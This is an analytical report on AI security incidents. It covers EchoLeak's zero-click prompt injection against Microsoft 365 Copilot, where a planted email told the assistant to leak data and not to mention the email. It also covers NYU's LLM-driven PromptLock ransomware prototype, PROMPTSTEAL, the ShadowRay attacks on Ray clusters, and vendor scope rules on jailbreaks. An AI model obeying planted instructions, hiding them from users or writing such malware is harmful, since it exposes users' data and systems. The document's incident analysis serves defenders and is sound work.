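Retrieval was less certain. An employee who had Copilot but never used it was safe, and Copilot might never have retrieved an email about an obscure subject. Aim therefore covered several common office subjects in one long email, and found that Copilot retrieved it in response to various questions. Ravia gives no success rate, so it is unclear how many emails an attacker would have needed to send to succeed.

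The defences did little to limit which customers were exposed. All three were part of the product as Microsoft ran it, and Ravia says that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. As far as anyone knows, then, every company whose staff used Copilot for ordinary work was exposed.

The possible damage depended on what was in Copilot's context when it answered. That could include the conversation so far, the documents retrieved for the question, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation. One successful email would not have exposed a whole mailbox, but a finance director's question about a planned acquisition would have put much more at risk than a trainee's question about holiday leave.

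EchoLeak was thus a live demonstration of a flaw that was widely exposed in production. As far as is known, it extracted data from Copilot only during Aim's tests, presumably from accounts that Aim controlled.

### Two severity scores

GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public copy of the vulnerability record, lists two base scores for the flaw: 9.3 ("critical") from Microsoft and 7.5 ("high") from NVD. CVEFeed's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) dates the NVD score to 10 July, a month after the news coverage.

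Microsoft and NVD agree that an attacker could work over a network, without an account or much difficulty, and that the loss of confidentiality could be high. But Microsoft judged that the attack could also affect something outside the vulnerable component's security boundary and alter some information, while NVD judged that it could do neither. Aim would side with Microsoft on the security boundary, since it calls this kind of flaw an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source gets a language model to use data the source has no right to.

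Both also recorded that the attack needs no user interaction, which is debatable because the victim has to ask a question. If Microsoft had recorded interaction as required, the CVSS score would have been 8.2, and the flaw would have been "high" on both scales. CVSS version 4 has an intermediate value for victims who only use a product normally, which suits EchoLeak better, but Microsoft scored the flaw under version 3.1.

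Microsoft's full rating also lists exploit code as "unproven" and notes an official fix. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025), an entry for another Copilot flaw, has the same ratings and gives an adjusted score of 8.1. News reports of EchoLeak used the 9.3 score.

Records of exploitation are just as easy to misread. On 14 June, CISA entered "none" under exploitation in its SSVC assessment, but Kaspersky's *KLA84828* (2025), an entry in the security company's threat database, states that public exploits exist. This refers to published attack methods, not attacks on customers. Kaspersky seems to be right, because Aim had published a detailed account three days before CISA's entry, so "public PoC" would have been the better SSVC value.

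### "Real-world", "critical" and "demonstrated"

The full title of Reddy and Gujral's paper calls EchoLeak "the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production LLM system". Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) mention that title in *The Agent Incident Registry*, a catalogue of public failures and attacks involving AI agents. They still code the event as demonstrated rather than realized because they found no documented harm to a customer.

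These labels are compatible with each other and with the critical CVE. The CVE means that a flaw existed and that exploiting it could do serious damage. The paper's title describes an exploit that worked on a product in commercial use. The registry's code means that nobody is known to have suffered a consequence. They would conflict only if "real-world" meant that criminals had used the attack, and Reddy and Gujral say there was no evidence of this.

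Elsewhere they more loosely call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection being "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration" in a production system, which many readers would take to mean that data was stolen. The word "first" also needs qualifying. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, called EchoLeak an extended variant of data-stealing attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia makes the narrower, more defensible claim that earlier attacks either relied on the user pointing the assistant at a malicious source or tightly limited what an attacker could take.

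The registry's label is also limited because it depends on what has been documented. EchoLeak would get the same label whether it had no victims or had victims who never found out. That rule is sensible for a catalogue built on published sources, but "demonstrated" does not mean that only researchers used the attack.

EchoLeak is one of the best examples of a near miss in the broad sense, though not in the narrow sense, because no attacker is known to have tried it and failed.

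### A fix that customers did not have to install

Copilot is a hosted service, so Microsoft could repair it for every customer at once. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) presents this as an advantage of the cloud. The attack had stopped working weeks before Aim published its report, so attackers could not learn of the flaw from the report and exploit it before customers updated.

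For years, many such flaws received no CVE, which caused a dispute in 2022. Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft: We Don't Want to Zero-Day Our Customers* reported that Amit Yoran, the head of the security company Tenable, had complained that Microsoft "silently" patched one of two flaws Tenable had found in Microsoft's Azure cloud service and played down the risk. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (June 2024) announced CVEs for cloud services, and a follow-up that November confirmed that they cover flaws requiring no action from customers. The EchoLeak record carries the tag "exclusively-hosted-service". heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* accordingly described the advisory as published only for transparency.

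Tools designed for installed software handle these records badly. GCVE's copy lists the affected version of Copilot as a dash because there is no version number. Long after the repair, it also shows a score of about 7 per cent from EPSS, a statistical forecast of the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. That is higher than the scores of 94 per cent of the vulnerabilities EPSS covers. Someone could still send the old email, but if Microsoft's fix works, no vulnerable copy of Copilot remains.

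The fix closed one route, and researchers have since found others. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (June 2026) described SearchLeak, another attack that used prompt injection to take emails and files from Copilot, this time after the victim clicked a link on a Microsoft domain.

### What "no evidence of exploitation" means

Microsoft told Fortune that Aim's report had allowed it to fix the problem "before our customers were impacted". Other accounts differ in how firmly they rule out exploitation. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported no evidence of malicious exploitation. Ravia writes in one place that Aim is "not aware" of any affected customers, and in another that Microsoft has confirmed there were none. Reddy and Gujral write in their timeline that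 later analyses confirmed the "absence" of exploitation, but in their text they claim only an absence of evidence.

All four appear to depend on Microsoft, so they are probably not independent checks. Aim could say what it had heard, but it had no access to other companies' mailboxes, and Reddy and Gujral worked entirely from public material.

The strength of a "no evidence" statement depends on whether anyone searched for attacks and how likely the search was to find one. A lack of customer complaints is almost no evidence that the attack went unused, because victims were unlikely to notice it. The planted text included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, and Reddy and Gujral say the most a victim would have seen was what looked like a broken link or image.

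A search by Microsoft would be much more informative, because Microsoft ran the service and from January had a working example of the attack to compare with its records. It had a fair chance of finding any attack that used an email close to Aim's. But an attacker who had found the flaw independently would have worded the email differently, and an email that reads like a normal message to staff is hard to pick out from millions of others.

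The flaw existed before Aim found it, and there is no public account of how long Copilot had been open to the attack. A search covers only the period for which records survive. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, a paper on reporting security incidents involving AI agents, that the six-month minimum for keeping logs under the EU's AI Act may run out before anyone recognises a compromise that attackers built up gradually. Microsoft did not say in its statement to Fortune which records it had searched, how far back they went or what it had looked for.

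### The most that zero detections can rule out

A simple calculation shows what a vendor would have to know to infer "few or no victims" from "no evidence". Suppose it monitors n customers and finds no attacks. Let p be the unknown share of customers who were attacked, and d the probability that monitoring detects an attack on a customer who was attacked.

With probability p × d, a randomly chosen customer is attacked and the monitoring catches the attack. The probability of no detection is therefore 1 − pd for one customer and, if customers are independent, (1 − pd)^n for all n.

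The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. If the true share were any larger, a result of zero would be even less likely than that. So we solve

(1 − pd)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − pd) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When pd is small, ln(1 − pd) is very close to −pd. So npd ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/(nd).

With perfect detection (d = 1) this is the "rule of three" that statisticians use when a trial records no adverse events.

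Neither n nor d is public for Copilot, so the figures here are invented. If n = 10,000 and d = 0.1, meaning that monitoring catches one attack in ten, the upper limit is 3/(10,000 × 0.1) = 0.003, or 0.3 per cent. At that rate, 30 of the 10,000 customers would be attacked, and monitoring would catch three of those attacks on average. With an average of three, the chance of catching none is about 5 per cent.

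The figure of 0.3 per cent is an upper limit, and the true number of customers attacked may well be zero. But if the vendor had 50,000 customers in all, the result would be compatible with attacks on as many as 150 of them.

The limit is very sensitive to d:

| Detection probability d (invented) | Upper limit on share attacked, with n = 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 3% |
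| 0.001 | 30% |

If d is below about 0.0003, there is no useful limit, because zero detections would be unsurprising even if somebody had attacked every customer.

The formula also rests on assumptions that a real case could easily break:

- The monitored customers resemble the rest. Spies who wanted the mail of three ministries would not pick targets at random, and a limit of 0.3 per cent is no comfort to the ministries.
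- Monitoring covers the whole period in which the attack worked. If it began in January 2025, it provides no limit for 2024.
- The vendor knows d. It could estimate d by planting harmless test attacks and counting how many its monitoring catches, but the tests would have to resemble what a real attacker would send.
- Detections are independent. This is the hardest assumption to defend for a hosted service, because one monitoring system usually watches every customer.

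Suppose d = 0.1 means there is a one in ten chance that the system recognises this kind of email at all, so that it catches either every attack or none. The chance of zero detections is then at least 90 per cent, however many customers were attacked. Monitoring more customers would never bring that chance down to 5 per cent, so the upper limit on p is 100 per cent.

### Why outsiders cannot check

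People outside the vendor can look for exploitation of installed software. They can run an old version as a honeypot and see who attacks it. They can also compare the software before and after a patch, and victims can hand over their machines for examination.

Little of this is possible with Copilot. The vulnerable version disappeared when Microsoft changed its servers, and nobody else has a copy. Reddy and Gujral did not reproduce the attack, and they note that some of their conclusions are inferences because Microsoft's filters are proprietary. They plan to build a sandbox that resembles Copilot, which should help people study defences but could not show whether anyone attacked the real service in the spring of 2025.

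A customer could search its mailboxes for suspicious messages, but finding one would prove only that someone attempted an attack. To learn whether Copilot had retrieved the message and where the answer had sent data, the customer would need records of what the assistant did, and the vendor holds most of them. Pustozerova and colleagues, one of whom works at Microsoft's Security Response Center, recommend that reports on compromised agents include any available execution logs and message histories. They also found that experts worry about such reports leaking private data, which is a fair reason for a vendor not to publish the raw logs.

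The parties who do speak about a case like this also have something to gain. Microsoft benefits if customers believe that nobody was harmed, and Aim sells protection against the kind of attack it discovered. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer also sells security products for agents. These interests don't show that any of them is wrong, and Microsoft's account may be entirely accurate. But a vendor that wanted outsiders to rely on its statement that nobody was harmed could publish the number of customers and the dates its search covered, along with the share of planted test attacks it found, without revealing anybody's mail.

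## PromptLock: a university prototype reported as ransomware

In August 2025, news outlets reported the first ransomware that used AI to write its own code. Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment. The program, PromptLock, was a prototype from a laboratory at New York University (NYU) and had no known victims.

### From upload to update

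On 26 August the Slovak security company ESET (2025) announced "the first known AI-powered ransomware". ESET researcher Anton Cherepanov had found the files on VirusTotal, a Google site where people upload suspicious files for many antivirus engines to scan. In an interview that ESET published, he said he reviews new uploads there as part of his daily work.

The files contained written instructions for gpt-oss:20b, a model that OpenAI had released that month for anyone to download. The model wrote short scripts to search a victim's files, copy them out and encrypt them, and the program ran them. ESET told The Hacker News (2025) that the upload had come from the United States on 25 August. ESET did not know who was behind it.

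ESET wrote that PromptLock "was not spotted in actual attacks" and was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work. In a press release the next day, ESET again called it a proof of concept but described the threat as "very real" and the discovery as a potential turning point in how cybercriminals operate.

On 28 August, NYU issued a press release about its study, according to NYU's *Cybersecurity News and Insights*. ESET updated its article on 3 September to say that the researchers had contacted it and that their prototype "closely resembles" the samples. *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, from NYU Tandon, the university's engineering school, says ESET learned of the samples' origin earlier, two days after ESET's announcement. If so, ESET left its article unchanged for several days after learning this.

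The study's lead author, Md Raz, said in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* that the team had uploaded the prototype during final testing. The team had not clearly marked it as academic work, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. Their paper states that they released no usable ransomware samples. That may be true, since NYU says the program does not work outside the laboratory, but they had still uploaded it without a clear label to a site that malware analysts search every day. A line in the file naming the university would probably have prevented the confusion.

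NYU's account also overstates ESET's mistake. iTnews, which the researchers had contacted, reported that ESET mistook the files for functional ransomware from malicious actors, and Raz spoke of an "erroneous belief that our prototype was in-the-wild ransomware". But ESET had called it a proof of concept in its article and press release. ESET correctly said that nobody appeared to have used the program, and it did not say who had written it, although its remarks about cybercriminals encouraged readers to guess.

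ESET still called the samples "the first known case of AI-powered ransomware" in its update. This is defensible if the phrase describes what a program can do, but many readers would expect a case of ransomware to involve a criminal and a victim.

### What the prototype did

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that works in four phases. It surveys the machine, picks out files that look sensitive, attacks those files, and writes a ransom note. The attack can copy the files off the machine, encrypt them or destroy them. A language model writes new code for each run, checks whether the code worked, and tries again if it did not.

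PromptLock's own author wrote the instructions it gives to the AI model, although CyberScoop and ThaiCERT both described this as prompt injection. Like the SesameOp malware, PromptLock uses AI as a tool rather than attacking it.

The team tested the program on a simulated Windows PC, a simulated company server, and a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer that stood in for an industrial controller. They prepared 30 sets of 200 to 500 files, ten for each machine, and planted ten sensitive files, such as tax returns or access keys, in each set. They tried two sizes of OpenAI's open model, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters.

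| Measurement | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Files found in the first scan | 98% | 98% |
| Sensitive files identified, PC | 78% | 83% |
| Sensitive files identified, company server | 72% | 78% |
| Sensitive files identified, industrial controller | 38% | 48% |
| Sensitive files identified, all machines | 63% | 69% |
| Chosen files on which the attack worked | 90% | 96% |

The last row covers every file the model chose, including harmless ones it chose by mistake. iTnews mixed up the two measures when it reported that the models had correctly flagged 63 to 96 per cent of sensitive files.

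The smaller model, which the VirusTotal samples used, wrote encryption code that ran successfully eight times but followed the intended method correctly only once. Raz and colleagues say an attacker could adjust the decryption tool for most of these errors, but in rare cases the files might be impossible to recover. The larger model always got the encryption right, but it often refused to read out the contents of sensitive files, completing that step in only 10 to 40 per cent of runs, depending on the machine. The program could still encrypt files after such a refusal.

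These figures may not describe the uploaded files exactly. ESET found that the destruction function in those files appeared unfinished, but destruction succeeded in 95 per cent of the relevant runs in the study. The team may have uploaded an earlier build.

Like Morris II, PromptLock is a laboratory attack. The researchers began each test with the program already running on the machine. They did not study how it would get there, spread to other machines or evade security software, or how a gang would collect the ransom. SecurityWeek argued that typical networks were unlikely to meet the program's requirements, because it relied on Ollama, software for running AI models on one's own hardware. ESET answered in The Hacker News that an attacker could run the model on another server and connect the victim's network to it, though the attacker would still need to get into that network first.

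Researchers also disagreed about how hard such a program would be to detect. Raz told CyberScoop that the major antivirus products had all missed the upload, and his team stresses that the generated code differs on every run. Cherepanov pointed out that the program that requests the code stays the same, so security software can learn to recognise it. Raz and colleagues also report that the program left few traces in a machine's activity, but they base this on a single monitored run in which it encrypted nine files. The system calls they plotted did not show the program overwriting those files, so the monitoring may have missed other signs too.

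### The evidence on the first day

ESET had to judge whether anyone had used PromptLock and who had written it. Most of the evidence it had in the first two days was consistent with either a criminal or an academic author.

| Observation | If a criminal wrote it | If a researcher wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to VirusTotal | The author is checking whether antivirus products catch it, or a defender has found a copy | The author is making the same check |
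| Working code | Needed for an attack | Needed for an experiment |
| No known victims | The tool is new, or victims have kept quiet | There were none |
| Destruction function apparently missing | Unfinished | Unfinished, or left out for safety |
| Bitcoin address reportedly linked to Bitcoin's creator, Satoshi Nakamoto | A placeholder to replace before use | A placeholder that will never receive money |

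The Bitcoin address was the best clue that the program was not ready for use, because victims would have paid somebody other than the attacker. It was much weaker evidence of who wrote the program, since criminals also make test versions. The instructions for the ransom note mentioned a personal computer, a company server and a power distribution controller, which closely match the three machines in the NYU experiments, but only someone who knew about the study could have recognised the match.

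Evidence of criminal use would have included an infected machine outside a laboratory, an email delivering PromptLock, or a ransom demand to a real person. A university's name in the file or a matching research paper would have suggested that academics wrote the program. The paper and its authors' statements eventually showed that it was a university prototype.

Analysts can also misjudge who wrote a program when they have the whole program to examine. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes VoidLink, malware so well engineered that analysts first attributed it to a coordinated team. A single developer had built it with a commercial AI coding tool, and investigators learned this from a security lapse, not from the malware itself.

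### Headlines and corrections

Outlets working from ESET's announcement drew different conclusions. The Stack used a cautious headline, *AI ransomware discovery not a cause for concern... yet*. TechRadar called PromptLock a proof of concept in the text of *The first AI-powered ransomware has been spotted*, but the headline also included the words "why we should all be worried".

Tom's Hardware's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* left out ESET's view that the ransomware was a proof of concept. Its subheading said hackers had found a practical use for local AI models, and the article joked that AI had won over "at least some ransomware operators". The site later published a separate story, *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project*, but the first one still had no correction in May 2026. The second story added a new error by saying that ESET had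 claimed to find the ransomware "in the wild".

The Hacker News made a better correction, adding the NYU explanation to the same page with a note giving the date and reason for the change. Its headline had credited the ransomware to "someone", and the article had reported ESET's doubts that the ransomware was operational.

ESET updated its research article and social media posts, but its press release had no correction in July 2026, and its interview with Cherepanov still did not mention NYU in September 2026.

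The "first" label had spread beyond the technology press. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national response team, circulated it in an alert, *PromptLock* (2025), on 28 August. Mexico Business News' *ESET Unveils PromptLock* (2025) repeated ESET's original claims two days after ESET's update. In October, *When AI Turns Against Us* (2025), from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, used PromptLock as an example of weaponised AI. In November, SiliconANGLE's *Google warns that a new era of self-evolving, AI-driven malware has begun* (2025) mentioned PromptLock in its coverage of attackers deploying AI malware "directly in active operations", though nobody is known to have deployed PromptLock.

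The OECD's incident monitor more accurately classifies PromptLock as an AI hazard, not an incident (*NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype*, 2025).

### Early warning and a false "first"

There is a good case for publicising a prototype before criminals build their own, because companies can start preparing before the first attack. Raz and colleagues estimate that a complete run costs about $0.70 with a commercial model, and argue that automation could make it profitable to extort small victims that gangs now ignore. They recommend planting decoy files, monitoring access to sensitive files and restricting connections to AI services.

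Raz told CyberScoop that it was good to see people discussing defences, and that presenting the program as "in the wild" had "really made coverage widespread". The mistaken label may have brought the work a larger audience, but defenders could take it seriously without that label. Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* described the sample as part of an academic study and still drew lessons from it.

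A false claim that an attack is the first of its kind can also lead defenders to prepare for the wrong attack. Around the time of ESET's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from and extort at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services. According to CyberScoop, the criminal used Claude Code to automate reconnaissance, harvest credentials and break into networks. NYU's prototype did not attempt the break-in. A security team that modelled its defences on PromptLock might watch for infected machines contacting an AI model, but an attacker who runs the model from his own computer need not create any such traffic on the victim's network.

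SecurityWeek's headline, *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real*, made the necessary distinction between the PromptLock prototype and real AI-powered ransomware. On the first day, describing PromptLock as "AI-powered ransomware of unknown origin, with no known victims" would have given defenders the same technical warning.

### PROMPTSTEAL: malware seen in operations

PROMPTSTEAL works in a similar way to PromptLock, but there is evidence that spies used it. It prompts an AI model for commands that collect system information and documents, runs them and sends the results to the attacker. In a November 2025 report, Google's threat intelligence team called it the first malware it had observed querying a language model in live operations. In its table of AI-using malware, the team labels PROMPTSTEAL "observed in operations" rather than experimental.

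Google linked the malware to APT28, a Russian government-backed group it calls FROZENLAKE. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* reports that the group deployed it against Ukrainian targets. Google also found newer samples whose developers had disguised the code and changed how the malware communicated with its operators. Continued development would also fit a research project, but use by an identified espionage group against real targets would not. ESET had identified neither a group nor real targets for PromptLock.

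The label does not show that the tool is reliable. iTnews notes that Google did not confirm whether PROMPTSTEAL's method of requesting commands from a model works reliably in practice. Google's evidence supports the claim that a hostile group used the malware, but it less strongly supports the idea that AI made the malware more effective than an ordinary program with the same commands written into it.

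## ShadowRay: a disputed vulnerability that attackers used

Unlike PromptLock, which had no victims even though some reporters treated it as a criminal weapon, ShadowRay was a series of attacks on real companies. Attackers spent months breaking into the companies' AI servers through a flaw that the software's developer did not accept as one. The flaw's public record, CVE-2023-48022, is tagged "disputed".

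Ray is an open-source framework that spreads a large computing job over many machines. Developers use it to train and run AI models that are too big for one computer. Anyscale, the company that maintains it, names Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among Ray's users.

Machines running Ray together form a cluster. Its owner can manage it through a dashboard, which includes an interface for submitting jobs, and a job can be any program. The dashboard required no password, so anyone who could reach it over a network could run code on the cluster, with whatever access the cluster had to data, credentials and expensive graphics processors.

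### Why Anyscale disputed the CVE

In late 2023, the security companies Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five problems in Ray. Ray's developer, Anyscale, replied on 30 November in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). It had fixed four of the problems, but it did not consider the fifth, the missing password check, to be a vulnerability "or even a bug".

Anyscale argues that Ray exists to run whatever code its users send it, so anyone who can reach the dashboard is, by design, already allowed to run code. A vulnerability normally lets people do something they were not allowed to do, but an attacker who runs code through the dashboard gains no extra privilege. Anyscale therefore draws the security boundary around the whole cluster and expects the owner to keep untrusted machines, including the public internet, outside it. The same instruction was in Ray's documentation.

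Anyscale had not added a password because it feared that users would trust the password too much and stop isolating their clusters. But it accepted that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication in a future release as an extra layer of defence.

Other developers are also frustrated by such reports. In a post on daniel.haxx.se, the maintainer of the file-transfer tool curl complains that it is close to impossible to get an invalid CVE removed. The curl project had to publish documentation explaining that one of its catalogued "vulnerabilities" was not a vulnerability. A CVE number alone is therefore poor evidence that the vendor is wrong.

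### Closed-network software on the open internet

Anyscale's argument depends on owners keeping strangers away from the dashboard, and many did not. Oligo Security, the company that discovered the attacks, found that many ready-made templates for installing Ray in the cloud set the dashboard to accept connections on every network interface. Ray's own guide for Kubernetes, a common system for running software across many machines, did the same. This setting may expose the dashboard to the internet unless a firewall blocks outside traffic. The industry experts Oligo consulted did not know that the dashboard could accept jobs.

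Anyscale assumed in its threat model that attackers could not reach the dashboard, but on these servers anyone could. Ray is fairly safe on a closed network, but on an open one strangers can take full control of it. The CVE's severity score of 9.8 applies to open networks. A research group with a properly isolated cluster would mainly need to worry about its own staff and intruders who had already got in some other way.

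According to Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*, the clusters it hosts for paying customers have authentication enabled, unlike Ray's default setup. This weakens the argument that a password might do more harm than good, although Anyscale could fairly reply that it also isolates those clusters itself rather than relying on customers to do so.

### Attacks since September 2023

R Street Institute's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign* dates the first public report of the attacks to 26 March 2024. In that report, Oligo Security traced the oldest recorded break-in to 5 September 2023, twelve weeks before the CVE record appeared. Attackers had opened a remote-control connection from a Ray cluster. The publicity and the dispute therefore cannot have caused the first break-ins, though the dispute may have let later ones continue.

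Much of the evidence came from the dashboards, which kept a history of every job and were open to anyone. Outsiders could therefore read what the attackers had done, which nobody outside Microsoft could do for Copilot. The attackers had installed programs that mined cryptocurrency on the victims' processors. One miner ranked 148th of 3,216 in a mining pool, a group that combines computing power and shares the proceeds. The job histories also showed that attackers had successfully run commands to copy password hashes, which are scrambled versions of passwords.

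This is exploitation in the wild with realised harm, at least in stolen computing power. The evidence of other losses is weaker. The researchers found database passwords and access tokens for OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe on compromised machines, but they mostly describe what an attacker could have done with them. They estimated that the machines and computing power involved were worth almost a billion dollars. That figure is based on the rental price of the hardware, which could reach $858,480 a year for a single machine, and not on what the victims lost or the attackers earned.

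MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* repeats the researchers' claim that this was the first known case of attackers exploiting AI workloads through vulnerabilities in AI infrastructure. The claim is easier to defend than ESET's "first", partly because it covers only attacks that exploit vulnerabilities and so excludes the 2022 PyTorch compromise, which did not depend on one. But the attack had little to do with AI itself and would have worked equally well on a cluster used for weather forecasting.

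### The second campaign

In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) reported on 18 November 2025 that a new group had been using the same flaw, possibly since September 2024. The attack could spread by itself because each compromised cluster searched the internet for more open dashboards. The group could also use its victims' machines to overload other people's websites.

The report gives firmer evidence of data theft than the 2024 report. Lumelsky and Elbaz found that the attackers had taken the login details of a company's production database. They could also reach 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets on another server. One compromised cluster had thousands of machines and would cost more than $3 million a year to rent.

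Closing the attackers' accounts achieved little. On 5 November, the code-sharing site GitLab removed the account that supplied the malware, and by 10 November the group was using GitHub, another such site. GitHub blocked the group on 17 November, but the group opened a new account within two hours and could still use the open dashboards.

The report's full title says attackers turned "AI against itself", partly because Lumelsky and Elbaz believe a language model wrote some of the attack code. They infer this from the code's structure and unusually thorough comments. They may well be right, but careful human programmers also write thorough comments, and the attack did not depend on who wrote the code.

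### Reachable, vulnerable and compromised servers

News stories about exposed servers often confuse the numbers of reachable, vulnerable and compromised servers. A server is reachable if an internet scan gets a response that looks like Ray. It is vulnerable if it would run a job submitted by a stranger, which a login page in front of it would prevent. It is compromised once an attacker has run something on it.

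Two days after the first report, Censys, a company that scans the internet, published a separate count in *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024).

| | March 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | "Thousands" (Oligo Security); 315 "affected" hosts (Censys) | More than 230,000, including some honeypots |
| Vulnerable | No separate count | "A portion", with no figure |
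| Compromised | "Hundreds" of clusters; "thousands" of servers (Oligo Security) | No total |

The two figures for compromised systems in 2024 can both be right, because a cluster contains many machines. Censys may have counted only the machine with the dashboard, and 315 hosts would then be consistent with "hundreds" of clusters. The Censys count is harder to reconcile with Oligo Security's statement that attackers had compromised thousands of "publicly exposed" servers, unless many owners had closed their dashboards in the two days between, or the scans used different methods to identify Ray.

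The 2025 total of 230,000 counts reachable servers, and it too is uncertain. Lumelsky and Elbaz elsewhere give "over 200,000" and call it a tenfold increase, which would imply about 20,000 exposed servers in 2024, but they also say there were only a few thousand then. One chart labels its count "vulnerable instances", although the text says researchers had confirmed only some of the servers as vulnerable or compromised. The report therefore does not support a headline about 230,000 hacked AI servers.

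A count of reachable servers can also understate what is at stake, because the cluster with thousands of machines might appear in a scan as a single address.

Even allowing for honeypots and changes in method, most of the servers exposed in 2025 must have gone online after the first campaign became public. Their owners evidently had not read the public warning or had not acted on it. This is the best argument for a secure default, which protects people who never read the documentation.

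### What the "disputed" tag changed

Under a CVE Program policy (2022), a record stays in the catalogue with a "disputed" tag if a vendor believes its product is behaving as intended, the person who reported the problem disagrees, and neither can prove the point. The tag is rare. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* counted 126 disputed records among the 31,103 from 2023, or about 0.4 per cent.

The "disputed" tag does not show whether a fix exists. Another of the five Ray problems, CVE-2023-48023, is also marked as disputed in GCVE's record (2023), but Anyscale said it had fixed all five except the missing password check.

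Many companies learn about vulnerabilities from scanners, which compare their installed software with lists of known flaws. Oligo Security reported that many scanners ignored disputed records and that OSV, Google's database of flaws in open-source software, did not contain CVE-2023-48022. Oligo sells a product that watches software while it runs, so it has an interest in showing that scanners miss vulnerabilities. But anyone could check whether OSV listed the flaw. Lumelsky and Elbaz reported that OSV has since recognised it, and GitLab has added it to its own scanner.

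The tag was only part of the problem, because the version number a scanner reads does not show whether Ray's dashboard is open to the internet. A warning would therefore have gone to every owner, including those whose dashboards were not exposed. There was also no safe version for patching teams to install, so owners had to check their networks.

Within days of the first report, Anyscale helped them do this by releasing a free tool that tests whether a cluster's ports are open to outside connections. It planned to build the test into Ray 2.11. Anyscale acknowledged that the tool could miss open ports and that a warning did not prove that a stranger could run code, because the tool does not test what is behind the port. Oligo Security praised Anyscale's security team for its quick response and full cooperation.

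The promised authentication took much longer. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) lists it as an option from version 2.52.0, which was available by late November 2025, two years after the promise. It was off by default, though Anyscale planned to change that in a later release. Anyscale now mostly agrees with its critics about what to do in practice, but still disputes that the issue is a vulnerability.

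### How AI vendors decide what counts

Other AI companies make similar decisions whenever a researcher reports a problem, and many publish rules about which reports they will accept. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied those rules at 264 companies with substantial AI products. They chose the companies from the market research firm Gartner's lists for nine kinds of AI product. They searched company websites, search engines and bug bounty platforms, where companies pay researchers for reporting flaws, and found 168 policies, some little more than an email address.

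The researchers sorted every passage about AI by its subject and by whether it accepted or excluded a type of problem. Two of them independently sorted a sample of 100 passages and agreed closely. The researchers also used archived copies of the policies to track changes up to August 2025.

They found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies, or 36 per cent. Only 48, or 18 per cent, explicitly mentioned AI security problems, though the share was 48 per cent among companies that build AI models.

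The policies that take a position treat different attacks very differently:

| Type of problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

In a jailbreak, users write prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. Piao and colleagues give acceptance rates of 71 per cent for prompt injection and 27 per cent for jailbreaks, but these rates cover only the few policies that mention those attacks. Ten acceptances among 264 companies is about 4 per cent.

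A vendor may fix AI flaws even if its policy doesn't mention them. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, does not mention AI problems in its policy but has fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code. The study therefore shows what a researcher can learn before sending a report, but it is weaker evidence of how vendors respond to one.

Google said it excluded jailbreaks because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and because a complete defence might be infeasible. The first reason largely explains why vendors exclude prompt injection less often. In EchoLeak, for example, the attacker planted text that put someone else's data at risk. OpenAI argued that problems with models are not separate flaws that it can fix directly. Seven vendors excluded some problems because the model was behaving as expected, which is similar to Anyscale's position on Ray.

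Some of these reasons are stronger than others. An attack that affects only the attacker may not involve a security vulnerability, though its output can still help someone harm others. Attackers may be able to use a problem whether or not the vendor can repair it. The argument that Ray works as designed may settle who is responsible for preventing attacks, but it did not protect Ray clusters from them.

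### From "out of scope" to missing from the lists

A vendor uses its scope rules to decide which reports it will pay for or investigate. Whether to assign a CVE is a separate decision, but the same vendor often makes it first, because many vendors are CVE Numbering Authorities, which can assign identifiers for flaws in their own products. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the authority closest to the product gets the first chance to assign a CVE. If it refuses or does not answer within 72 hours, and the flaw is already public, a higher body in the programme must decide. If the flaw is not yet public, the person who found it has to start a dispute.

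Under the CVE rules, an authority may not refuse a CVE solely because the product uses AI, and it should normally treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities. But a finder has to know the process and be willing to pursue it. The 72-hour target for assigning an identifier also starts only after somebody has determined that a vulnerability exists, according to minutes of a CVE Board meeting.

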